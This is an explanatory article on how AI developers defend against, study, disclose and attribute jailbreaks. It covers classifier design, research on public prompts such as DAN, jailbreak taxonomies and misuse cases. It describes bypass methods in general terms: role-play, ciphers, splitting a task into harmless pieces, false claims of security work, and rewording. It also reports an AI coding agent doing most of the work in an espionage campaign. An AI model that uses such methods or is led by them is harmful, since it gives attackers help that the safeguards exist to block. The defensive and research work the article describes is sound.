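# How AI developers track, attribute, share and fix jailbreaks

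## What a jailbreak is and how developers defend against one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with separate systems, limiting who gets access, and monitoring after the fact.

Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot politely refuses. Another customer asks for a short scene in which two retired policemen argue about the same book over lunch, and a few lines in, one of them names the murderer. Both customers wanted the same fact, and only the text around the request differed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security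 (CNAS), reproduces a famous early example called "Do Anything Now", in which ChatGPT refused a harmful prompt but answered the same prompt once a user had added a block of text.

The bookshop's customer learned nothing they could not have read on the last page of the novel, so the jailbreak gave them no uplift. Safety teams use that word for what a model gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Most arguments about particular jailbreaks are about how much uplift they provide. A model that repeats something any search engine would find has misbehaved, but it has not made anyone more dangerous. Some tricks fall outside the subject altogether. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not try to stop people extracting its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), and publishes them itself.

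### The layers of defence

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is an example of a model with layered defenses. Anthropic lists four layers: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training, or refusal training, teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It was the main defence in the early days of chatbots. CNAS notes that systems were trivial to jailbreak at that time.

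A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Fable 5's classifier for cyberattacks works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A probe, which is a simple detector attached to the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), screens all traffic. A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the classifier combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. When a block occurs, on most interfaces an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

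Developers use access controls to limit who can use each version of a model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted defenders of critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model under two names, with verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted version.

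Offline monitoring looks for misuse in stored logs. Some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless individually, so the pattern is visible only in the logs. Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention of all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, including that of business customers. After complaints about data retention, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September 2026 a system in which customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention, which presumably means there are no logs of their traffic to review.

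A jailbreak has to defeat refusal training and, where there is one, the classifier at the same time, because the classifier can block an answer even if the model produces it. A jailbreak does not defeat access controls, which attackers get around in other ways, such as stealing an account or lying on an application. It also does not erase logs, so the developer can still ban the account and fix the classifier after a successful jailbreak.

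Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models with their developers' cooperation, show how much the extra layers add. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team there needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it on other harmful topics. He attributed the gap to companies' targeted investment in defenses, including separate classifiers, against a narrow set of dangers. This also explains why a company can be right to describe a new model as robust even when strangers post its offensive output within hours. None of these defenses helps much once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone who has them can remove the guardrails.

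### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and transfer

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. The "Do Anything Now" prompt was universal because users could attach it to almost any question, including questions about weapons, hacking or sexual content.

Some company documents use "universal" more narrowly. In its tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it unblocked most or all *cyber* tasks, even if it did not work on biology. The meaning of "no universal jailbreak" in a test result therefore depends on which domains the term covers.

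A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse takes many steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may have to find a new one for each stage of an intrusion. In the UK institute's early work on Fable 5, testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. They took about two more days to extend it to tasks in which the model uses software tools over many turns. In those tasks, the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps but did not reliably complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that it had limited time to test and was still adapting its methods, so these times do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

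A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another. This is common enough that attackers try existing jailbreaks first. Davies described a model that was broken in ten minutes by an attack that was already public. But transfer isn't guaranteed. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests that an outside partner combined with 30 publicly known techniques.

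### Why the boundary leaks, and what it costs to move it

A classifier does not consult a list of forbidden sentences. It learns from examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sets out the sequence for biology: staff write a set of rules separating allowed from blocked content, experts comment on them, the team produces training data from the rules, and then it retrains the classifier and checks the result. For cyber, Anthropic started from a collection of forbidden exchanges, reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it most feared, and kept adding attacks that its automated red-teamers generated. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do.)

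The result is approximate because the examples cover a small fraction of what people can type, and the classifier has to extrapolate to the rest. It will sometimes extrapolate wrongly, and an attacker needs to find only one such error. CNAS concludes that better data can sharpen the boundary, but that the boundary will stay exploitable because no model generalises perfectly. This argument rests on how machine learning works and is not a proof, but the evidence so far supports it. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. In April 2026 his institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible".

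Developers can make their models harder to jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The earlier one took ten minutes to break and the later one took more than seven hours. The difficulty also varies a great deal between companies. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two of them, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking either of the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300.

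There is a further difficulty that no amount of training data removes. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that defenders and attackers ask for the same thing. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code may come from its owner or from a thief, in the same words. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifier should always block.
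- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which it also blocks on Fable 5, even though security professionals do this work daily.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, where many requests should pass but the classifier still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, where any block is a false positive: a harmless request that a safeguard stops by mistake.

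The blocks on low-risk and benign requests are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains them with a diagram of five rows. Each row shows requests ranging from benign through ambiguous to harmful, with a line where blocking begins. In row A, which represents earlier models, the line is slightly inside the benign range, so the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The range between the line and the ambiguous requests is the safety margin. Row B shows Fable 5, which has a wider margin because its line is much further into the benign range. The other rows add jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak (row C) gets past the classifier, but only with a request inside the margin that was very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak (row D) produces one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one (row E) makes a whole class of them possible.

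The margin works as a buffer, because an attacker who fools the classifier slightly gets only content that is nearly harmless. However, widening the margin on a given classifier unavoidably blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users.

A better classifier can ease the trade-off between blocking misuse and allowing benign use. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, though professional research questions stayed blocked. In September Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, but part of that drop came from a policy change that let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, blocking some of those requests would have counted as correct.

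### From discovery to publication

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their finding shows the stages a jailbreak report passes through, though not in a tidy order.

**Discovery** can come from almost anyone, including the developer's own red team, contracted testers, a government institute, another company or a hobbyist. Many developers run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic ran one with the testing company Gray Swan. Its private part targeted Fable 5, and its public part, which targeted similar defences on an older model, had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Outsiders who test without an invitation risk a banned account or a lawsuit, so researchers ask for safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who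 test in good faith.

Whoever finds a jailbreak normally reports it to the developer in private. Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies. The US government also learned of Amazon's finding and responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

**Reproduction** is the developer's job, sometimes shared with a government institute, and it tests both whether the jailbreak works and whether the output was really forbidden. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak days after Fable 5's launch, and that the company said it was not a real one. Paid testers also produce doubtful cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes 11 candidate jailbreaks from the firm Trajectory Labs. One turned out on review to be permitted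 work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into pieces that were each allowed, without showing the model the overall aim. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic read this as reassuring, which is defensible as far as uplift is concerned, but the same sessions show that a classifier screening a conversation cannot detect a purpose that the conversation never reveals.

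Anthropic ran the tasks from the Amazon finding on other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration. This evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

**Rating the severity** comes next. The industry has draft scales but has not agreed on one. The developer usually makes the first judgement. In June, the government and the company disagreed about the severity.

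**The fix** also came from the developer. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and by Anthropic's count it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

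**Notice to other companies** matters whenever a technique might also work on their models. The finder can write to each developer, the first developer can pass the finding on, or both can go through a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which relays reports between finders and vendors. Software security has an established routine for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. The period during which everyone agrees to keep the flaw from the public is called the embargo.

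**Publication** falls to the finder, the developer or the coordinating body, depending on what they have agreed. Anthropic's public account of the Amazon finding described what the technique obtained but not how to do it. A vendor can usually release the details of an ordinary software bug once customers have installed the patch. A jailbreak is harder to close off, because a classifier that stops 99% of attempts still lets some through and protects only the models of the company that trained it.

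## Public jailbreak prompts: collecting them, sorting them and finding their authors

People share many jailbreaks publicly instead of reporting them privately. In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted jailbreaks on open forums, copied one another's and voted on which ones worked. The best known were versions of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, or DAN, which tells ChatGPT to play a character who is free of its rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a year's worth of jailbreak prompts and traced how they spread.

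### Collecting the prompts

The team drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two existing datasets. They chose the Reddit forums by counting posts that mentioned ChatGPT. For Discord, they searched for "ChatGPT", checked the 20 largest servers in the results, and kept those with a channel for collecting prompts.

To tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, the researchers relied mostly on the people who had posted them. They counted a post on the main ChatGPT forum as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". They also counted everything on the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak and on JailbreakChat, a website devoted to jailbreaks. They picked out the jailbreaks themselves only in the two datasets. The full collection had 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks.

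As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. This suggests that people can recognise a jailbreak. It is weaker evidence that the tags are accurate, because the published figure measures how often the three agreed with one another, not with the original posters.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *JailbreaksOverTime* because they wanted to train a detector on the same collection. They used a larger release, which had 2,674 entries after they removed duplicates, and confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the entries they rejected were long role-play stories written to draw out explicit content, which nobody could reuse for a different request. This doesn't make the original labels wrong, since a narrow jailbreak is still a jailbreak, but it does mean that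 1,405 is not a count of general-purpose techniques.

### Families of text

Shen and colleagues then grouped the prompts by wording. For each pair they calculated the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked every pair that scored above 0.5. Using a standard algorithm, they found 131 densely linked clusters of prompts, which they call "communities".

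About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts across seven sources and lasted 208 days.

The original DAN prompt and its close variants form one of the large clusters. The earliest appeared on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began appearing on other forums and on Discord about a month later. The cluster stopped spreading in October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. The prompts in another large cluster, which began in February, falsely state that ChatGPT has a developer mode. They also use several other tricks, including a false explanation of why the model has no information about this mode. They averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), against 426 for the DAN cluster.

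Most families started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, however, the websites contributed more than three quarters of the jailbreaks. One family, which the researners named "Anarchy", stayed on Discord for 109 days before reaching a website and 142 days before reaching Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest this was because people there had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

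### How well the prompts worked

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which makes 107,250 samples, and tested six models.

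GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. These averages combine topics that the model guarded very differently. On illegal activity, it answered 5% of the questions without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best. On political lobbying, it answered 97% without a jailbreak and only 90% with one, because some of the prompts suited the topic so badly that they caused refusals. The researchers' ranking of lobbying as the topic most vulnerable to jailbreaks mostly reflects the fact that the model had hardly any safeguard there to begin with.

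People had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked at least 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on two open models, ChatGLM and Vicuna. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days.

The researchers' tests only weakly support their suggestion that the popular prompts were the ones that worked. When they sampled 129 prompts from the small clusters, the average success rate was 64%, barely below that of the large families. Sixteen of the prompts exceeded 95%, so a developer who tracked only the trending jailbreaks would have missed some of the strongest.

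The team repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version was about as vulnerable as the March version. On the November version, the average success rate fell to 10% and the best prompt's rate fell to 48%. This version also refused to calculate 1 + 1 when the question was attached to one of the old jailbreak prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard, without announcing it, that detected the jailbreak prompts regardless of the question.

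### What posting records reveal about authors

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific was a Discord account that posted 36 across three servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted the prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

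Attribution here means establishing who devised a technique. Dates and wording can show where a text first appeared among the places searched, and which later texts probably derive from it. The inference is strong for near copies, since two people are unlikely to write the same 400 words independently. It is much weaker for ideas, because the idea of asking a chatbot to play a character without rules could easily occur to several people in the same week, and they would word it differently.

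The prompt may also be older than its first recorded date. Its author may have tried it earlier in a private chat, or in a post that somebody later deleted. Anyone who had watched only Reddit, for example, would have dated "Anarchy" 142 days too late and credited whoever brought it over from Discord.

Tracing a prompt to an account does not identify the person who posted it. One person can run several accounts, and Shen and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify anyone. They list no accounts for the 79 prompts from JailbreakChat. Posting a jailbreak also does not show that the poster used it for harm, and someone who copies it from a forum to write scam emails leaves no trace on the forum. Only the developer's own logs and account records can connect a prompt to its misuse.

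People who submit jailbreaks to bug bounties are easier to identify, because they want the money and the credit. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, publishes profiles of its researchers and a leaderboard alongside the jailbreaks it discloses. An entry there shows who reported a technique to 0DIN, but that person may have learned it from someone else.

### What has changed since 2023

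The public record of jailbreaks has become harder to follow. JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, so for a 2025 study of how jailbreaks change over time, Piet and colleagues had to reconstruct the site from 188 Internet Archive copies, all from 2023. They recovered 76 distinct universal prompts with their vote counts, and used the votes to simulate which prompts people would have tried each day. These simulated attempts make up about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset, so the study mostly describes jailbreaks from 2023.

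Jailbreak prompts changed enough within that year to weaken a detector trained only on the first month, which missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When the team retrained it every week on its own past classifications, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% over the period and flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. This worked because the prompts changed slowly, which may be partly due to how the team built the dataset, with the same 76 prompts recurring day after day. The team also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

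Usage logs record what people type, not just what they post. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on a dozen measures of complexity, such as vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses, and found almost no difference. In the one dataset that covers a long enough period to show change over time, the complexity of what users wrote stayed flat while the models' replies became less toxic. They conclude that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders isn't happening, at least among ordinary users.

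The difficulty is that they count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic scorer rates both the user's text and the model's reply as toxic, whatever the user intended. By this definition, a user who trades insults with a chatbot has jailbroken it, while a polite, encoded request for help with a weapon would probably pass as normal. We can learn from the finding that people who write toxic messages write fairly simple ones, but little about the techniques that worry safety teams.

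For those, the better evidence now comes from people whom developers pay or invite to attack their models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, the British and American government institutes, and the academic literature. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and some combine several strategies. Role-play, which dominated the forums in 2023, appears only among the other nine.

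This set is hand-picked, so it can't show how common ciphers are among attackers in general. It does suggest that a forum archive is no longer a good sample of the strongest jailbreaks, because the people who find them can now send them elsewhere. Some later become public in a processed form. 0DIN's public index lists dozens of disclosures, each named after a tactic such as "Patent Litigation Framing" or "Hex Recipe Book", and many of them worked on several models.

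### Three ways of classifying a jailbreak

Names like these identify a jailbreak but not its type. Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying jailbreaks, and the schemes differ partly because they use different criteria.

Suppose a customer combines three tricks in a message to the bookshop chatbot from the beginning, which must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. The customer replaces "murderer" with a euphemism, puts the whole question in Morse code, and asks the chatbot to play a retired policeman who does not answer to the shop.

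**Surface form.** Some schemes sort prompts by what they look like. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that screen conversations, has three categories: obfuscation of language and symbols, psychological manipulation, and manipulation of meaning and structure. The policeman falls under psychological manipulation and the Morse code under obfuscation, but the euphemism matches none of the techniques the benchmark names. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) divides jailbreaks into seven families and would put the policeman under impersonation and the Morse code under encoding.

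**The weakness exploited.** *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why such prompts work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. DAN does this by giving the model many instructions for playing its character, so that refusing would mean disobeying them. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so the model may understand a request in a form it was never taught to refuse. On this account, the policeman exploits competing objectives, while the euphemism and the Morse code exploit mismatched generalisation.

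Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models, so they tested the idea indirectly. One of their attacks, which relied on particular instructions about the wording of the answer, obtained forbidden content from GPT-4 on 25% of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed those instructions and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero. The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests in one common encoding, while the weaker GPT-3.5 complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode them. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that fail on a weaker one, until its safety training covers them.

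*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third weakness, a lack of robustness, to this scheme, along with a class of "mixed attacks" for anything that uses at least two of the weaknesses. The bookshop message would be a mixed attack, which is accurate, but the shop couldn't tell from that label what to repair.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that gives each technique an identifier. Security teams like these identifiers because anyone who sees one in a report can look up the same definition. But a single entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, covers role-play, obfuscation and seven other strategies for writing prompts, as well as programs that generate jailbreaks automatically and changes to a model's weights. The customer's three tricks therefore all get the same identifier,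 as would a stolen model with its refusals removed.

The message also fits other entries in the catalogue. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* covers encodings, and *LLM Prompt Crafting* covers writing and refining a prompt that gets past defences. The entry on prompt injection includes prompts that a user types directly to obtain harmful content.

0DIN's catalogue is much finer-grained. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* has three levels (category, strategy and technique) and takes its structure from a study of how people who attack language models describe their own work. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool* lists Morse code and DAN as separate techniques. 0DIN scores severity separately.

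| Scheme | Playing the policeman | The euphemism | The Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BELLS-O* | Psychological manipulation | No technique of that name | Obfuscation |
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Mismatched generalisation |
| MITRE | LLM Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak; also LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 0DIN | Fictionalizing: roleplaying | Language: stylizing | Language: code and encode |

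These disagreements could keep two companies from noticing that they have the same jailbreak. If each filed this message under its most obvious feature, one might choose role-play and the other encoding. If both used MITRE's broad entry, they would file it under the same heading, but every other jailbreak would be filed there too.

In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng criticize existing taxonomies for concentrating on how attackers manipulate prompts and neglecting why the manipulation works. The criticism is fair to most of the schemes here, though not to Wei and colleagues' work. Why an attack works matters most to the people who have to fix the model. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests,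 at least one of their other attacks succeeded. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against that one format, but the underlying weaknesses remained.

### Why matching the text fails

The simplest way to block a known jailbreak is to store its text and reject any message that contains it, but this fails if a single letter changes. A looser rule, such as the similarity score that Shen and colleagues used to find families of prompts, still works after small edits but not after the prompt is translated or put into code. In Morse, the policeman message consists of dots, dashes and spaces, so it would score close to zero against the same message in English, although the chatbot might understand both.

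Slight rewording can get jailbreak prompts past the safeguard that OpenAI apparently added in November 2023. Shen and colleagues passed blocked prompts through machine translation, had another model rephrase them, or introduced typing errors. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. For the most effective prompt, errors in a tenth of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 86%. The researchers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than the original wording.

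Combining techniques makes the problem worse because combinations are stronger and there are many of them. The best single encoding attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 succeeded on 34% of requests, while their three combined attacks succeeded on 56%, 69% and 94%. Thirty techniques can make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Many of these would be useless, but a blocklist would need an entry for every wording of each one that works. Producing combinations also takes little compute. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* are all templates, some with an encoding step, and applying them to a new request doesn't require a language model.

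Matching on meaning instead of characters has a different drawback. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories, which also ask the model to play a role. A filter broad enough to catch the jailbreaks would also block many of those ordinary prompts.

Piet and colleagues tried to recognise a jailbreak by its effect rather than its text. Their monitor checks conversations in which the model has given a harmful answer. It uses a language model to separate the request from the wrapping around it, puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapping, and sends the results to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the wrapping is very probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught some computer-generated attacks that were unlike anything in the data and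 that the retrained detector had missed.

The monitor is less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of those that produced harmful output and wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless prompts. With millions of conversations a day, a 1% rate creates too many false alarms for automatic blocking, and the researchers suggest using the monitor to flag possible new threats for human analysts. It can detect a jailbreak only after it has succeeded once, and it will miss narrow jailbreaks, which stop working when the request inside them changes.

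## Tracing misuse to the people behind it

Forum records can sometimes show who first posted a jailbreak. Attribution can also mean identifying who used a technique to do harm, whether or not they wrote it. That work starts with the developer's own records.

Investigators may find that two conversations used the same technique, came from the same account, or involved the same actor (a person or an organisation). None of these findings implies the others, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose the bookshop finds the same Morse-code question in chats from forty customer accounts. Forty strangers may have copied it from a forum, or one person may have opened all forty accounts. Even two questions from a single account may come from different people, such as a married couple who share the password.

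Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives a real example of each mismatch. By Anthropic's account, the competing Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Some of the fraudulent accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news.

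### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, with the safeguards bypassed. Buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft described the network in a 27 February post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Masada, 2025).

The network's members collected customers' credentials that were exposed on public sites, used them to break into the accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

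Account records alone would therefore have led Microsoft to its own customers. Microsoft did not say in the post what it noticed first, how it connected the stolen accounts, or when it cut off the thieves' access. It said more about how the people behind the aliases were identified, and much of the identifying information came from outside its logs.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on, and the filings became public in January. Members of the network then speculated about who the John Does were on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Someone claimed anonymously that a member called "Fiz" had leaked a real name on two sites used by programmers, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some members published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.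 Others wrote to the lawyers to blame one another, including one who emailed on 11 January to say that "drago" was the person they were looking for.

In February Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, known online as Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

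Microsoft presented the four identifications as fact, without saying how confident it was, although they were still allegations in a civil suit. Tips from people trying to shift the blame are weak evidence on their own. The seized website may have provided stronger evidence, but Microsoft did not explain in the post how it checked the names.

### GTG-1002

The second case began with an attack in progress. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for actors it has seen abusing AI.

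The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and by using software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Paid testers later split tasks the same way when they attacked Fable 5.1.

Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack" led it to detect the group in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic published its report in November.

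Anthropic used the logs to work out in detail how the group operated. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second, far too many for a person to direct each one. Claude took in much more data than it put out as text, so Anthropic inferred that it was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

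Anthropic published much less about who was responsible. It called GTG-1002 "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without qualification, but named no person, company or agency. It did not give its reasons or explain how it had linked the accounts. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its custom malware, but GTG-1002 used little of it because it relied mainly on open-source tools.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the November 2025 case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be looser wording, but "suspected" is what the published evidence supports. Showing that a government sponsored an operation is harder than showing which accounts took part in it, and outsiders have no way to assess Anthropic's conclusion about sponsorship.

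### The evidence and how it combines

A developer starts with the records that most online businesses keep: email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and the network addresses people log in from. One match with an outside record can be very informative. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of groups two security firms were already tracking.

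Careful operators leave fewer of these traces. Anthropic says Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections to make it look like ordinary household traffic.

Repeated prompt patterns can link accounts that share no registration details. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh used a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Two strangers are unlikely to choose those numbers independently, so accounts that use them are probably running the same software. If the software is private, they probably have the same operator.

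Conversations can be the best evidence, because people tell chatbots about their work. Anthropic banned accounts behind three Iranian propaganda operations. The operators had used VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, but in their chats they repeatedly named their locations, employers and jobs. Anthropic compared these statements with the official branding on the operators' documents and with public information about them.

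OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes similar material from the Russian case. The operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs and used it mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). Such reports are good evidence of what the operators were working on but weaker evidence of what they achieved, since people have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. This case also shows why a search for jailbreaks would miss a lot of misuse. Anyone may ask a chatbot to write a work report, and OpenAI banned these accounts because of the covert operation the reports served.

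Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the company. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines Mandiant's findings with data from Gemini and the group's own research. Google can therefore sometimes study an attack from the victim's side as well as the attacker's. In the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude.

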